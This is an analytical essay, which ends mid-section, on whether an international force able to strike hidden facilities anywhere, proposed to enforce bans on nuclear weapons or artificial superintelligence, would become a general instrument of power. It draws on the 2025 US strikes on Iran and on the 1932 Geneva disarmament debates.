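# Why a force able to strike any facility is a general instrument of power

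## What is a strike-anywhere enforcement force, and why would anyone want one?

An enforcement force is a body of armed units that an international organisation or a group of states keeps or authorises to stop violations of a worldwide ban. A strike-anywhere force, the strongest version, could destroy a prohibited facility in any country without the host government's permission, even if that government had hidden, buried or defended it. Soon after 1945, people proposed such forces to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. The idea has returned in debates about banning artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

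Supporters want the force for only one job. Critics doubt that anyone could limit it to that job, because a weapon that can wreck a buried laboratory can also wreck a buried command post.

### When the host government is the problem

Most bans are enforced without military strikes. A state that joins one declares its sites, lets inspectors in and prosecutes its own citizens if they cheat. Other states watch with satellites and spies, and if they find a violation, they complain and then impose sanctions. Nearly all of this depends on the government that controls the territory. It admits the inspectors and makes the arrests, and sanctions work only if it gives in. If that government is running the banned project, or sheltering the people who are, other states can still put pressure on it, but the project may be finished before the pressure works.

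The case for a strike-anywhere force depends on how much harm one violation can do. A secret store of chemical shells is a grave breach, but the ban still protects people elsewhere. A hidden nuclear weapon in a disarmed world is more serious because its owner could threaten states that can't retaliate in kind. Supporters of an ASI ban think a violation would be worse still, because they believe that building ASI anywhere would endanger everyone.

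That is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, insist that a halt must cover all countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to human extinction. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are based on the gaps between developers in late 2025 and could easily be wrong, but the argument holds as long as there are other developers who would keep going.

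So some planners want a last resort that works without the host government's consent. They do not expect to use it often, because few governments would pay to build a secret plant if they all believed it would be destroyed.

### Mandate, reach and two kinds of threat

A force's mandate is the task for which its controllers may lawfully use it, such as destroying undeclared plants that enrich uranium for weapons. Its reach is the set of targets it could physically destroy, whatever their legal status. A bomber squadron whose mandate covers three enrichment plants may have every power station, air base and presidential palace within flying range in its reach.

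An enforcement force would need to make two kinds of threat. Deterrence means threatening someone to keep them from acting, as when a government shelves its plans for a secret reactor because it expects the building to be destroyed. Compellence means threatening someone to make them act, or to make them stop something they have already begun, as when the same government is given a deadline to tear down a half-built reactor. Compellence is more worrying for anyone who wants to limit how the force is used, because whoever sets the deadline also chooses what to demand.

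A force can also be diverted from its original purpose in two ways. In mandate drift, its lawful controllers gradually widen its tasks. A council might authorise strikes on weapons plants, then on the factories that supply them, then on the air defences that protect the factories. In capture, a faction, commander or state seizes the force against its rules, as when a general takes over the bases and starts issuing his own orders. A safeguard against one may not prevent the other, because drift can happen with every step properly authorised. For example, a lock that needs several keys could stop the general but would not stop the keyholders if they all agreed to widen the force's tasks.

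### Who would own the weapons?

The phrase "international force" covers at least three arrangements, and arguments about them often go wrong because people have different ones in mind.

In the most ambitious arrangement, an international body owns a standing force, with its own aircraft or missiles, crews and commanders. The Stassen Plan, an early proposal to give an international force a small stock of atomic bombs, is an example. No member state can stop such a force by keeping its planes at home, but creating the force also creates a new armed power. Proposals to keep the stock of weapons small, or to scatter the bases across many countries, mainly concern this form, because only someone designing a force from scratch can choose its size and location. Capture is also most serious in this form, so it is where rules requiring several parties to approve a strike, and constitutional controls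 generally, are most relevant.

States can instead lend contingents, meaning units that the lending state still pays, equips and can recall. United Nations peacekeeping works roughly this way, since the organisation has no army of its own and depends on member states for troops. The hope that reliance on members will keep a force to its mandate applies mainly to lent contingents, because a government can withdraw its units from a war that the mandate doesn't cover. But it can also withdraw them just before a legitimate strike.

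Under the third arrangement, a treaty licenses states to use their own armed forces against violators. It creates no new force, and its reach is whatever those states already have. This may be the mildest option for a small state, since it adds nothing to the arsenals that state already fears, but the licence makes those arsenals politically easier to use. The record of limited military missions, and of how often they stayed limited, is mainly relevant to this arrangement, because states have flown such missions with their own forces and claimed some wider authority for them. A rule that several parties must consent matters here too, although a state that owns its bombers can always ignore a refusal.

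Some of the hardest questions about a strike-anywhere force arise whoever owns it. Finding and destroying a hidden site takes the same equipment no matter who pays for it. Any such force also raises the questions of whether that equipment works on other targets and how much obedience a threat of destruction can secure.

### How the idea came to AI

The current argument started in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME. Yudkowsky (2023) wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and to cap the computing power anyone could use in training, with no exception for militaries. States would track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he argued, other states should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium,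 and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Readers mostly remember the airstrike, but the rest of the sentence matters at least as much for the design of a force. The target is in a country that has not signed any agreement, and the trigger is an intelligence report that someone is building a cluster, which may come long before any dangerous system exists. The passage also does not specify who would carry out the strike.

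Written proposals since 2025 have begun to fill that gap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is of the licensing kind and would authorise member states to take military action against AI hardware as a last resort. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), describing a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He acknowledges that this invokes force, but wants it to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." This is a case for deterrence, which at best would make strikes unnecessary. Besides the force's weapons, deterrence depends on governments believing that they will be left alone if they comply.

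No such treaty is close to adoption, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. But the ban itself has active supporters. Tens of thousands of people signed a call for one in late 2025, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Interest in stopping AI projects by intervention also extends beyond people who want a ban. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. In that case the United States would be acting on its own account, with no worldwide ban to enforce.

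Data centres have already become targets in an ordinary war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire suppression systems added water damage. Iranian state media said the facility in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations. These were known commercial buildings, so the attacks are weak evidence of how hard finding or disabling a hidden facility would be.

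### Could fear of the race be enough?

A special force may not be necessary. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes and replies that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough" once political leaders understand how dangerous a race to ASI is.

The argument assumes, as advocates of a race do, that the first state with ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, a state that races invites attack from rivals who fear for their survival. It also risks losing control of the system. Even if it succeeds, the few people in charge could gain so much power that democracy at home ends. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds ASI, and should race only if it expects others to.

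Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with made-up payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. The threshold is lower still if racing is worse compared with mutual restraint. Verification could then miss quite a lot of cheating and still be enough, and punishment would add little.

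The weak assumption is that winning alone is worth only 2. A government that is confident of controlling ASI, and expects to finish before anyone can react, may value winning alone at 50. It will then race even if it is certain that its rival is holding back. Scher and colleagues want military action available for these governments, which wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as a prize. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the remedy is to spread understanding of the danger. That seems right but incomplete, because a ban that fails with one violation must hold even against the last government to be persuaded.

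A further difficulty is that, in their account, racing is unattractive partly because states fear being attacked for it. If every state lost the ability to strike a rival's data centres, some of that fear would go. Their reply may therefore remove the need for an enforcement force while leaving the power to strike in national arsenals, under no mandate.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world of roughly this kind, in which rival states keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They doubt its stability, because it lasts only while states can see into and disrupt each other's projects. They rate its risk of war as high, and that of an internationally coordinated halt as low. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour the halt, but the comparison fairly presents the case for an agreed system of enforcement,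 since threats of force may be present with or without an agreement.

### The fear of world government, and a narrower claim

Since 2023, critics of a long AI halt have also worried about what happens if enforcement works. The simplest version of their argument is that an authority strong enough to stop every country from building something is strong enough to rule every country.

In the longer version of the argument, a country that defects from a halt could become enormously rich, much as tax havens profit from breaking ranks, and governments have never managed to close those down. Enforcement would have to outweigh that temptation everywhere and for decades. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, and accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this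 went on. They would therefore restrict the research behind this trend as well, which the critics see as one more activity to police. Regulators also tend to widen their scope over time, even when the technology and public opinion stand still. If this went far enough, the result would look like a world government with intrusive powers over computing and speech, and no outside power would be left to resist it if it turned tyrannical.

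Not all of these critics treat that as decisive. At least one would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that it is. The MIRI researchers admit that their plan could enable some authoritarian abuse, but argue that unrestrained development could enable worse abuse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is, which no study of weapons can settle.

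The claim about striking power is narrower, and it can be true or false independently of the rest. Enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons would not require anybody to watch laptops or censor papers on algorithms, yet a force that could bomb a concealed enrichment plant in any country would raise the whole problem of reach. A system of chip inspections backed only by sanctions might justify every fear about surveillance without involving a strike force at all. The timing also differs, because cheaper computing expands a regulator's task over years, while a strike force has its full reach on the day it becomes operational, even if nobody ever widens its mandate.

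The narrower claim is that a force able to destroy one kind of facility anywhere, against the host's will, can also threaten most other kinds, and that this gives whoever controls it power over matters far outside the ban. The claim could fail because the weapons are too specialised to threaten much else, or because governments refuse to change their policies under threat. Even if the power is real, the right rules about numbers, bases, consent or ownership might keep anyone from using it.

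## What does it take to destroy a hidden site in any country?

Whether a force able to strike anywhere could threaten much besides forbidden laboratories depends on what the force would consist of, and bombs are a small part of it. Destroying a hidden site requires a strike chain, a series of steps from first suspicion to confirmed destruction, each with its own equipment and people. A failure at one step can waste the work done at all the others.

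### The strike chain

The force first has to find the site. This takes satellites, aircraft that intercept signals, informants and analysts. They have to cover the whole world constantly, because nobody knows in advance which government will cheat.

Then someone has to work out what the site is for. A tunnel may hold centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), missiles, or nothing yet. In 2020, Iran began digging under Pickaxe Mountain, near its enrichment plant at Natanz. Six years later, Western intelligence agencies still saw it only as a potential shelter for future nuclear work, according to Gulf News' *Verification gaps and hardened sites complicate US response to Iran's nuclear moves*.

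Next, aircraft or missiles have to get past radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles to reach the target. Stealth bombers may get through undetected. Otherwise the force needs its own fighters, decoys, and weapons that destroy air defences. If no neighbouring country will lend a base, the force also needs tankers to refuel its aircraft in flight.

Almost any accurate weapon is enough against an ordinary building. Drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. An underground site requires a penetrator, a weapon built to explode deep underground or inside reinforced structures. The largest American one, the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, weighs 30,000 pounds (about 13.6 tonnes). Only the B-2 stealth bomber can carry it, two at a time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force drops 14 MOP bombs on Iranian nuclear sites*, so using it also requires a fleet of these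 unusual aircraft.

Afterwards, analysts have to establish whether the strike worked. If it did not, the force must strike again, with weapons and crews it kept in reserve, against a defender who now expects it. Meanwhile, the force and the countries that host its bases have to withstand any retaliation by the site's owner.

### A measured case: Iran, June 2025

In the early hours of 22 June 2025, Iranian time, the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a large nuclear research complex at Isfahan. Attackers rarely publish detailed numbers about strikes on buried facilities, but the United States did so for this one. None of the three sites was secret by then, so the raid tested the ability to find hidden sites much less than it tested the later steps of the chain.

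Seven B-2s flew 18 hours from the United States to Iran, refuelling several times, while other aircraft flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at surface buildings at Isfahan. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers to look for Iranian aircraft and missile batteries, and fired first at possible air defences. The bombers then dropped 14 penetrators, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to an official whose account PBS carried. The operation used about 75 guided weapons and more than 125 aircraft. Most of these figures come from a briefing by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025).

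The seven bombers in the main group each dropped a full load of two penetrators, 14 in total. About 17 other aircraft took part for each of these bombers. Caine also thanked the military commands responsible for transport, space and cyber operations, among others. Such services are the force's enablers, the intelligence, refuelling, transport and command services that strike units need to operate.

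These numbers are a rough guide to what the job needs. The United States used what it could spare, and a poorer military might have managed with fewer decoys and escorts. But the Americans also had help that an enforcement force could not count on. Israel had been bombing Iran since 13 June, and Caine acknowledged that the mission benefited from some of that bombing along its approach route. Iran's fighters never took off, and Caine knew of no shots fired at the bombers. A force attacking a country with intact defences would have to clear its own route.

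Fordow also shows how much the bomb depends on intelligence. The plant lies under nearly 90 metres of rock, while widely circulated graphics put the penetrator's reach at about 60 metres, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The planners therefore aimed at two ventilation shafts, which Iran had capped with concrete in the days before the raid. Caine described the plan four days after the raid, in the briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). Six bombs were assigned to each shaft. The first was to knock off the cap, and the next four were to drop down the shaft at more than 1,000 feet per second and explode inside the complex. The sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Every bomb had its own angle, heading and fuze setting.

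To plan the strike, the Americans had to know where the shafts led and what was at the bottom. Two officers at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in buried targets, had studied Fordow for more than 15 years, including the digging, the geology, the electrical systems and the equipment going in and out. Early on they concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant, and they worked with industry to develop one. An international force with the same bombers but without those years of study would have been much less likely to succeed, and it can't know in advance which site to study.

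The Americans did not try to penetrate the tunnels at Isfahan, where US officials believed nearly 60% of Iran's enriched uranium was stored. Bertrand and Cohen reported for CNN that Caine told senators this was because the site was so deep that penetrator bombs would probably not have worked.

### What the strikes achieved

President Trump immediately announced that the enrichment facilities had been obliterated. In a preliminary report, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated the setback at a few months. The DIA judged that the lower levels at Fordow and Isfahan were still operational behind collapsed entrances, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The CIA thought several key facilities would take years to rebuild. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback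 at one to two years, "probably closer to two", according to FDD's *'We're Probably Thinking Closer to 2 Years'* (2025).

Some of this was politics, but such damage is also hard to assess. The DIA wrote its report about a day and a half after the strike, with low confidence, and noted that it would need weeks to gather the data. A penetrator leaves no ordinary crater to photograph, because it explodes far below the surface. Caine added that the units that carry out a strike do not assess the damage, since they would be judging their own work. This rule is sensible, and it means that an enforcement force needs a second organisation that can determine what was destroyed underground.

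By November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the 2025 campaign by Israel and the United States had destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants. It is less clear what happened to the uranium. In August, after further attacks on nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) gave two estimates. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had estimated that Isfahan held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, estimated that only 265 to 287 kilograms were there and up to 80 were at Fordow. Most of the material is in cylinders about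 the size of scuba tanks, so people could move it without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels.

Inspectors could not pinpoint the remaining plant, even though Iran had told them it existed and named the city. Iran declared the new enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, Reuters reported, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held any nuclear material. American or Israeli intelligence may know more.

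### The sizing rule

Fordow is one site under one mountain in Iran, so it may not show what a force would need to destroy hidden sites elsewhere. Because violators choose their sites after looking at the enforcement force, rather than at random, a planner can't size that force by working out what a typical hidden site would need and adding a margin.

Suppose a violator can pick from ten sites. Nine would each take 20 aircraft to destroy and the tenth would take 300, for an average of 48. A force of 48 aircraft could destroy any of the first nine, so the violator would build at the tenth. To close off every option, the force must be large enough to destroy the hardest site in the best-defended country willing to host one, rather than the average site.

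Something like this seems to have happened at Pickaxe Mountain. According to Scientific American, Iran started the tunnels to replace a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz that was damaged by an explosion in July 2020 and may have been an Israeli target. The tunnels are more than 300 feet down. The GBU-57 can go through a few hundred feet of earth or clay, but probably only a few dozen feet of hard rock. The Irish Times' *Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump's reach* (2026) reported that the site was still untouched in April 2026, after the June 2025 raid and more than five weeks of new attacks.

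A force that can't get through the rock could collapse the entrances, cut the power and come back whenever the owner starts digging again. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* says strikes might disable Pickaxe Mountain for a time, but calls continuous bombing unsustainable. Keeping a mountain closed for years would also require a different kind of force, one with more or less permanent command of the air over another country.

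The sizing rule has limits. A harder site costs more and takes longer to build, and satellites can watch the digging. Few governments will host a project that endangers them. Deterrence also does not require certain destruction. Suppose a project costs *C* to build and is worth *V* to its owner if it survives, and the force has a probability *p* of destroying it in time. If there is no other punishment, the owner goes ahead when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*. If *C* is 4 and *V* is 10, any *p* above 60% deters the owner.

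*p* has to be higher for owners who value the prize highly. If *V* is 50, *p* has to exceed 92%. These numbers are invented, but a government confident of controlling a superintelligence, or one that wants the only bomb in a disarmed world, would value the prize highly. Supporters of a strike-anywhere force want it mainly for use against such owners, so they have the most reason not to relax the rule.

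### When the host has nuclear weapons

Iran answered the June 2025 raid the next day by firing ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The Americans expected the attack and had moved most people off the base. About 44 American soldiers stayed to operate two Patriot air defence batteries. Their crews had come from Korea and Japan, and Qatari crews fought alongside them. Caine believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history. The Pentagon had no reports of American casualties.

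An air defence that stops nearly every missile is good enough against conventional weapons, but a single nuclear missile that gets through could destroy a city. "Any country" includes the states that have nuclear weapons, and one of them might run the forbidden project itself. To strike a site in such a state, the force would have to destroy the host's arsenal first, shoot down whatever the host launched, or threaten retaliation so terrible that the host would accept the loss of its facility and launch nothing. That threat would probably require the force to have nuclear weapons of its own. Any of these three capabilities would make the force a match for a great power.

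Governments saw this problem early, when the proposed ban was on nuclear weapons. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) traces American thinking about a nuclear-armed United Nations from 1945 to 1962. In December 1945 a committee set up by the US secretary of state concluded that the UN could not in practice use such weapons against the great powers. Each had a veto in the Security Council and would not give it up to expose itself to UN bombs. In 1958 the British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, secretly proposed an international police force with kiloton nuclear weapons and clear superiority over every disarmed nation. He thought the force might need its own factories to make the weapons, so that no country gained special access.

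The Kennedy administration publicly adopted this aim. The plan Kennedy presented to the UN General Assembly in September 1961 would have disarmed all states in stages while strengthening a UN peace force to the point "where no state would have the military power to challenge it." The plan did not specify what weapons the force would have.

That gap became a dispute at the disarmament talks in Geneva in the spring of 1962. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, accused the United States of wanting a nuclear-armed UN force as a scheme to prolong the nuclear threat and dominate other peoples. India wanted the force to have only light arms. Arthur Dean, for the United States, replied that Washington was not insisting on nuclear weapons but would not rule them out. He argued that even after every state had destroyed its arsenal, some irresponsible group might turn out to have kept a few bombs or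 made new ones. A force without nuclear arms, he said, would "keep the mice in their cages while the lions went roaming freely". The British backed Dean and said it was no good making a world safe for bandits.

Dean was right that a lightly armed force could do nothing about a state that had cheated successfully. But Moscow had argued the summer before that nothing guaranteed an international force with such weapons would serve peace, and that some state or group of states might use it to expand. Dean's argument does not answer that concern and, if anything, adds to it, because the force he described would be stronger than anyone who might object. The talks did not resolve the question, which Kennedy's officials had privately decided to leave open, and the administration later dropped the idea.

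Under the 1961 plan, national arsenals would have shrunk while the UN force grew, so the force would only have had to outmatch countries that cheated. But a ban on superintelligence alone would not disarm anybody, so the force enforcing it would face every existing nuclear arsenal from its first day.

### A force for small and middling states

The obvious alternative is a force that can act against every country except the nuclear powers. Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed roughly this in 1956. Each of the three nuclear powers of the time would contribute a squadron with small nuclear weapons to a UN air force, and the UN could use a squadron only if the country that supplied it voted in favour. Stassen accepted that the force would be "of no significance" to those three, though it would be large compared with other countries' armed forces. Its main purpose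 was to discourage a fourth country, and then a fifteenth or twentieth, from building the bomb. State Department officials expected other governments to see the force as either an empty gesture or "a club held over less powerful states by the nuclear powers".

How well a force that can strike only states without nuclear weapons can enforce a ban depends on what is banned. If the ban is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, the force can strike any country that is still trying to build its first bomb. Once a country succeeds, the force can no longer strike it, so a government that thinks it is close has a strong reason to hurry.

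The loss is greater with superintelligence because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The force therefore couldn't strike the projects nearest to the forbidden line. Something else would have to restrain those two countries, perhaps a treaty that each finds worth keeping. The force could then deal with developers elsewhere that are behind, which would have some value if they are only a couple of years behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate.

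The exemption would also extend to small states with a nuclear-armed protector, which may be nearly as safe from attack as the protector itself. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, made a similar point in November 1945, in a secret memorandum arguing against giving atomic bombs to the Security Council. He warned that a great power could use its veto to shield a small aggressor. A violator who can choose a host country would look for one with such a protector. The states still open to attack would be those with neither nuclear weapons nor a protector willing to risk a war for them.

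Even the weaker force would not be small. Iran is a middling state with no nuclear weapons, yet the June 2025 raid there took more than 125 aircraft and 15 years of study, and it did not try to destroy the tunnels at Isfahan. A force meant to reach every such country would have to be more capable than the one that struck Iran.

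## Why can a force built for one kind of target be turned on others?

The aircraft that struck Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 could have destroyed a great many other things there. Power stations, refineries and ministries stood above ground, in known places, within range of the same bombers. The central argument about strike-anywhere forces generalises from cases like this:

1. Whether a force can destroy a target depends on physical facts, such as how deep the target is, how well defended, how far away and how well hidden. Its legal status makes no difference.
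2. To carry out its mandate, the force must be able to destroy the hardest prohibited site that anyone might build.
3. Most of the things a government values are easier to destroy than that site.
4. A force that can carry out its mandate can therefore destroy most of the things a government values.

Suppose every target has a difficulty score *d*, and let *D* be the highest score the force can manage. The force can then destroy any target with *d* ≤ *D*, lawful or not. If a laboratory under a mountain scores 90, a command bunker 70, an air base 40 and a power station 15, a force built for the laboratory needs a *D* of at least 90, so it can destroy the other three as well.

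Narrowing the mandate does little to limit the force's reach. If lawyers cut the list of lawful targets from a hundred sites to just the mountain, *D* stays at 90 and the reach is the same. They could lower *D* only by exempting the hardest sites, and violators would then build there.

The argument is about what the force could do, whatever anyone intends. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, made a similar point about bombers in November 1932. In a speech quoted in *World police for world peace* (2009), he told Parliament that in the next war any town "within reach of an aerodrome" could be bombed at once, with distance the only condition he gave.

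Figures from a 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva broadly support the claim that most valuable things are easier targets. In a report printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), air experts estimated that an aircraft needed a useful load of five to six tonnes to do serious damage to permanent fortifications. About three tonnes was enough against a military air base. Almost any aircraft that could lift something besides its pilot might be effective against a city, if it had the range and carried gas or incendiary bombs. The experts called their figures indicative only, and the weapons have changed completely since. But fortifications are still among the hardest fixed targets, and cities are still large and easy to hit.

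### Other uses for the same equipment

Bombs are only one part of the strike chain, and most of the other parts are at least as easy to redirect.

| Capability | Mandated use | Unmandated use |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrators | Destroying a buried laboratory | Destroying a leadership bunker |
| Accurate bombs and cruise missiles | Wrecking a data centre | Wrecking a power station |
| Satellites, intercepts and informants | Finding an undeclared plant | Watching troops or political opponents |
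| Weapons against air defences | Clearing a route to the plant | Leaving the country open to any attacker |
| Tankers and long-range aircraft | Reaching a site when no neighbour will lend a base | Reaching any capital in the same way |
| Reserves for repeated strikes | Keeping a tunnel closed | Keeping a port or airport closed |
| Missile defences at the force's bases | Surviving retaliation for a lawful strike | Surviving retaliation for an unlawful one |

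Some of this equipment is specialised. A 13.6-tonne penetrator is a wasteful way to destroy a power station, and the force would own few of them. But only 14 of the roughly 75 guided weapons used in the June 2025 raid were penetrators. Penetrators can also be used against rulers' bunkers, which are buried for the same reason as violators' laboratories.

Intelligence may be more specialised than the bombs. An analyst who can recognise a centrifuge hall from its ventilation shafts would need new training to track a politician. This is only a partial limit on the force, because the locations of some other targets, such as parliament buildings, are publicly known.

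### Targets that move

A single difficulty score is too simple because targets can be hard to strike in different ways. A president who sleeps in a different house every night may be under a roof that almost any bomb could destroy, but the force has to learn the address and get a weapon there before morning, and fifteen years of studying one mountain would not help it do that.

Scoring depth, defences, distance, concealment and movement separately is more accurate. The force can then destroy a target only if it at least matches the target's score on every one. Suppose the force scores 9 out of 10 for depth but only 2 for movement. It could destroy a power station that never moves, but not a president who scores 0 for depth and 9 for movement.

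Another difficulty with armies in the field is that they contain so many targets. A force built to destroy a few buildings would run out of weapons long before it had destroyed all of an army's vehicles. It could still hit the bridges, fuel depots and headquarters that the army depends on, but it could not occupy territory or stop a determined invasion by itself.

The argument therefore holds best for fixed targets, and its conclusion should be that the force can destroy most of the *fixed* things a government values. Those still include the electricity grid, ports, dams and the seat of government.

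Separate scores also strengthen the argument in one way. Suppose one violator might build deep under a mountain in a weakly defended country, and another just below the surface in a strongly defended one. A force ready for both needs deep penetrators and a way through strong defences. If it can use them together, it can also destroy a deep command bunker in the strongly defended country, a harder target than either site it was built for.

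### The search for offensive weapons at Geneva

Perhaps designers could build weapons useful for only one purpose. Governments tried to distinguish weapons by purpose in 1932, at the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 April the delegates approved "qualitative disarmament", which meant choosing whole classes of weapons to ban or place under international control. They asked expert commissions to identify the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

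The land experts agreed that all artillery can serve attack or defence, and that the heaviest mobile guns, which could break strong fortifications, threatened national defence most. They disagreed about guns below that level, with different groups putting the limit at about 100, 155 or 220 millimetres.

Tanks were even harder to classify. Many delegations wanted to count all of them as offensive. Britain proposed a limit of 25 tons, and France replied that only tanks of about 70 tons could attack permanent fortifications. The French also argued that defenders need tanks to counter-attack, and that a very heavy tank may be the most defensive kind because it can hardly leave the ground prepared for it. Other delegates worried that factories could turn farm tractors into tanks. The Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported that the committee could not agree on whether any single land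 weapon was offensive. That slightly overstates the disagreement, given what the committee had agreed about the heaviest guns.

The naval argument was no more productive. Time reported that when a French delegate called Germany's "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, a German delegate asked about the big ships that had blockaded German ports in the World War.

Much of the failure at Geneva was political. Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, cabled Washington that an American officer on the technical committee blamed political motives for its failure to define tanks. The states defeated in 1918 wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties had denied them, while France wanted no restriction on mechanised warfare. The failure is therefore weak evidence that nobody could ever draw such a line.

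Some delegations wanted to name bombers as the most offensive aircraft, but the air commission found it could not simply list them, because several important countries used the same aeroplanes for bombing and scouting. Britain also relied on aircraft to "police and control undeveloped regions" of its empire, according to a government statement in Hansard (1932). The same aircraft could therefore do police work in a colony and bomb a city in a European war.

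Banning military aircraft would not have solved the problem. The Spectator (1935) pointed out that any aeroplane that carries a passenger could carry the same weight in bombs, although most would make poor bombers. A good bomber must carry a heavy load and fly far, fast and high, and a force meant to strike anywhere would look for the same qualities.

The experts did agree about poison gas, which drifts out of its users' control and can reach civilians far away, but they defined it mainly by use. Rutgers (1932) wrote in *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons*, a report for the special committee on the subject, that chemicals become weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". The committee also wanted to cover devices made specially for gas warfare, so a few pieces of equipment did have a recognisable purpose, but a bomber with ordinary bombs has no such distinguishing feature.

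By July the conference was also concentrating on how states used aircraft. Madariaga (1932) explained in the *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that the conference's resolution proposed to prohibit air attacks on civilians and, if states could agree on how to make the rule effective, to abolish all bombing between them. Another plan from the talks, printed in *Defining International Aggression*, would have limited national bombers and given the League superior air strength. This would have changed who held the most powerful aircraft without making them any more specialised.

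### Forces that cannot travel

European peace researchers returned to the problem in the 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other across Germany. They proposed non-offensive defence, in which armed forces could defeat an invasion but not carry one out. Anders Boserup, a Danish researcher, developed the idea of mutual defensive superiority, in which each side's defence is stronger than the other side's attack, so both can be safe at the same time. He wrote about it in *The Foundations of Defensive Defence*, a collection he edited with Neild (1990).

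*The spiderweb defense* describes a design for land forces from a study group of soldiers, politicians and scientists that included Lutz Unterseher. Light infantry would hold a web of fixed positions across the country, and armoured units would move between them like a spider. The armour could counter-attack inside the web with the infantry's support, but would lose that support if it crossed the border.

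This does partly build a purpose into a force. An infantryman in a prepared position in Bavaria cannot threaten Moscow, whatever his orders. But the distinction is not clear-cut, because the tanks in the web are ordinary tanks, and a government could build up their supplies and send them abroad. *Offensive versus Defensive*, a critique of the movement, argues that the line between attack and defence has historically been far more complicated than the designs assume.

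The idea has come back since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Unterseher has applied it to Ukraine's future defence, and an article in War on the Rocks recommends that NATO's eastern members create a mobile net of dispersed artillery.

An enforcement force that must be able to strike anywhere could not copy these defensive designs, because they work by giving up range. In *Principles for Building Confidence and Stability into National Defenses and International Security*, adapted from their earlier work with Unterseher, Knight and Conetta (2021) call any force built to project power into other countries provocative unless political and organisational restraints reliably hold it back. So even supporters of defensive design look beyond the design of the weapons for ways to restrain a long-range force.

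### Weapons with a remote lock

Electronics offer another way to restrict a weapon without shortening its range. In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of US-supplied equipment. Zittrain (2014), in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, asked why tanks and missiles should not have the kind of switch that makes a stolen iPhone useless.

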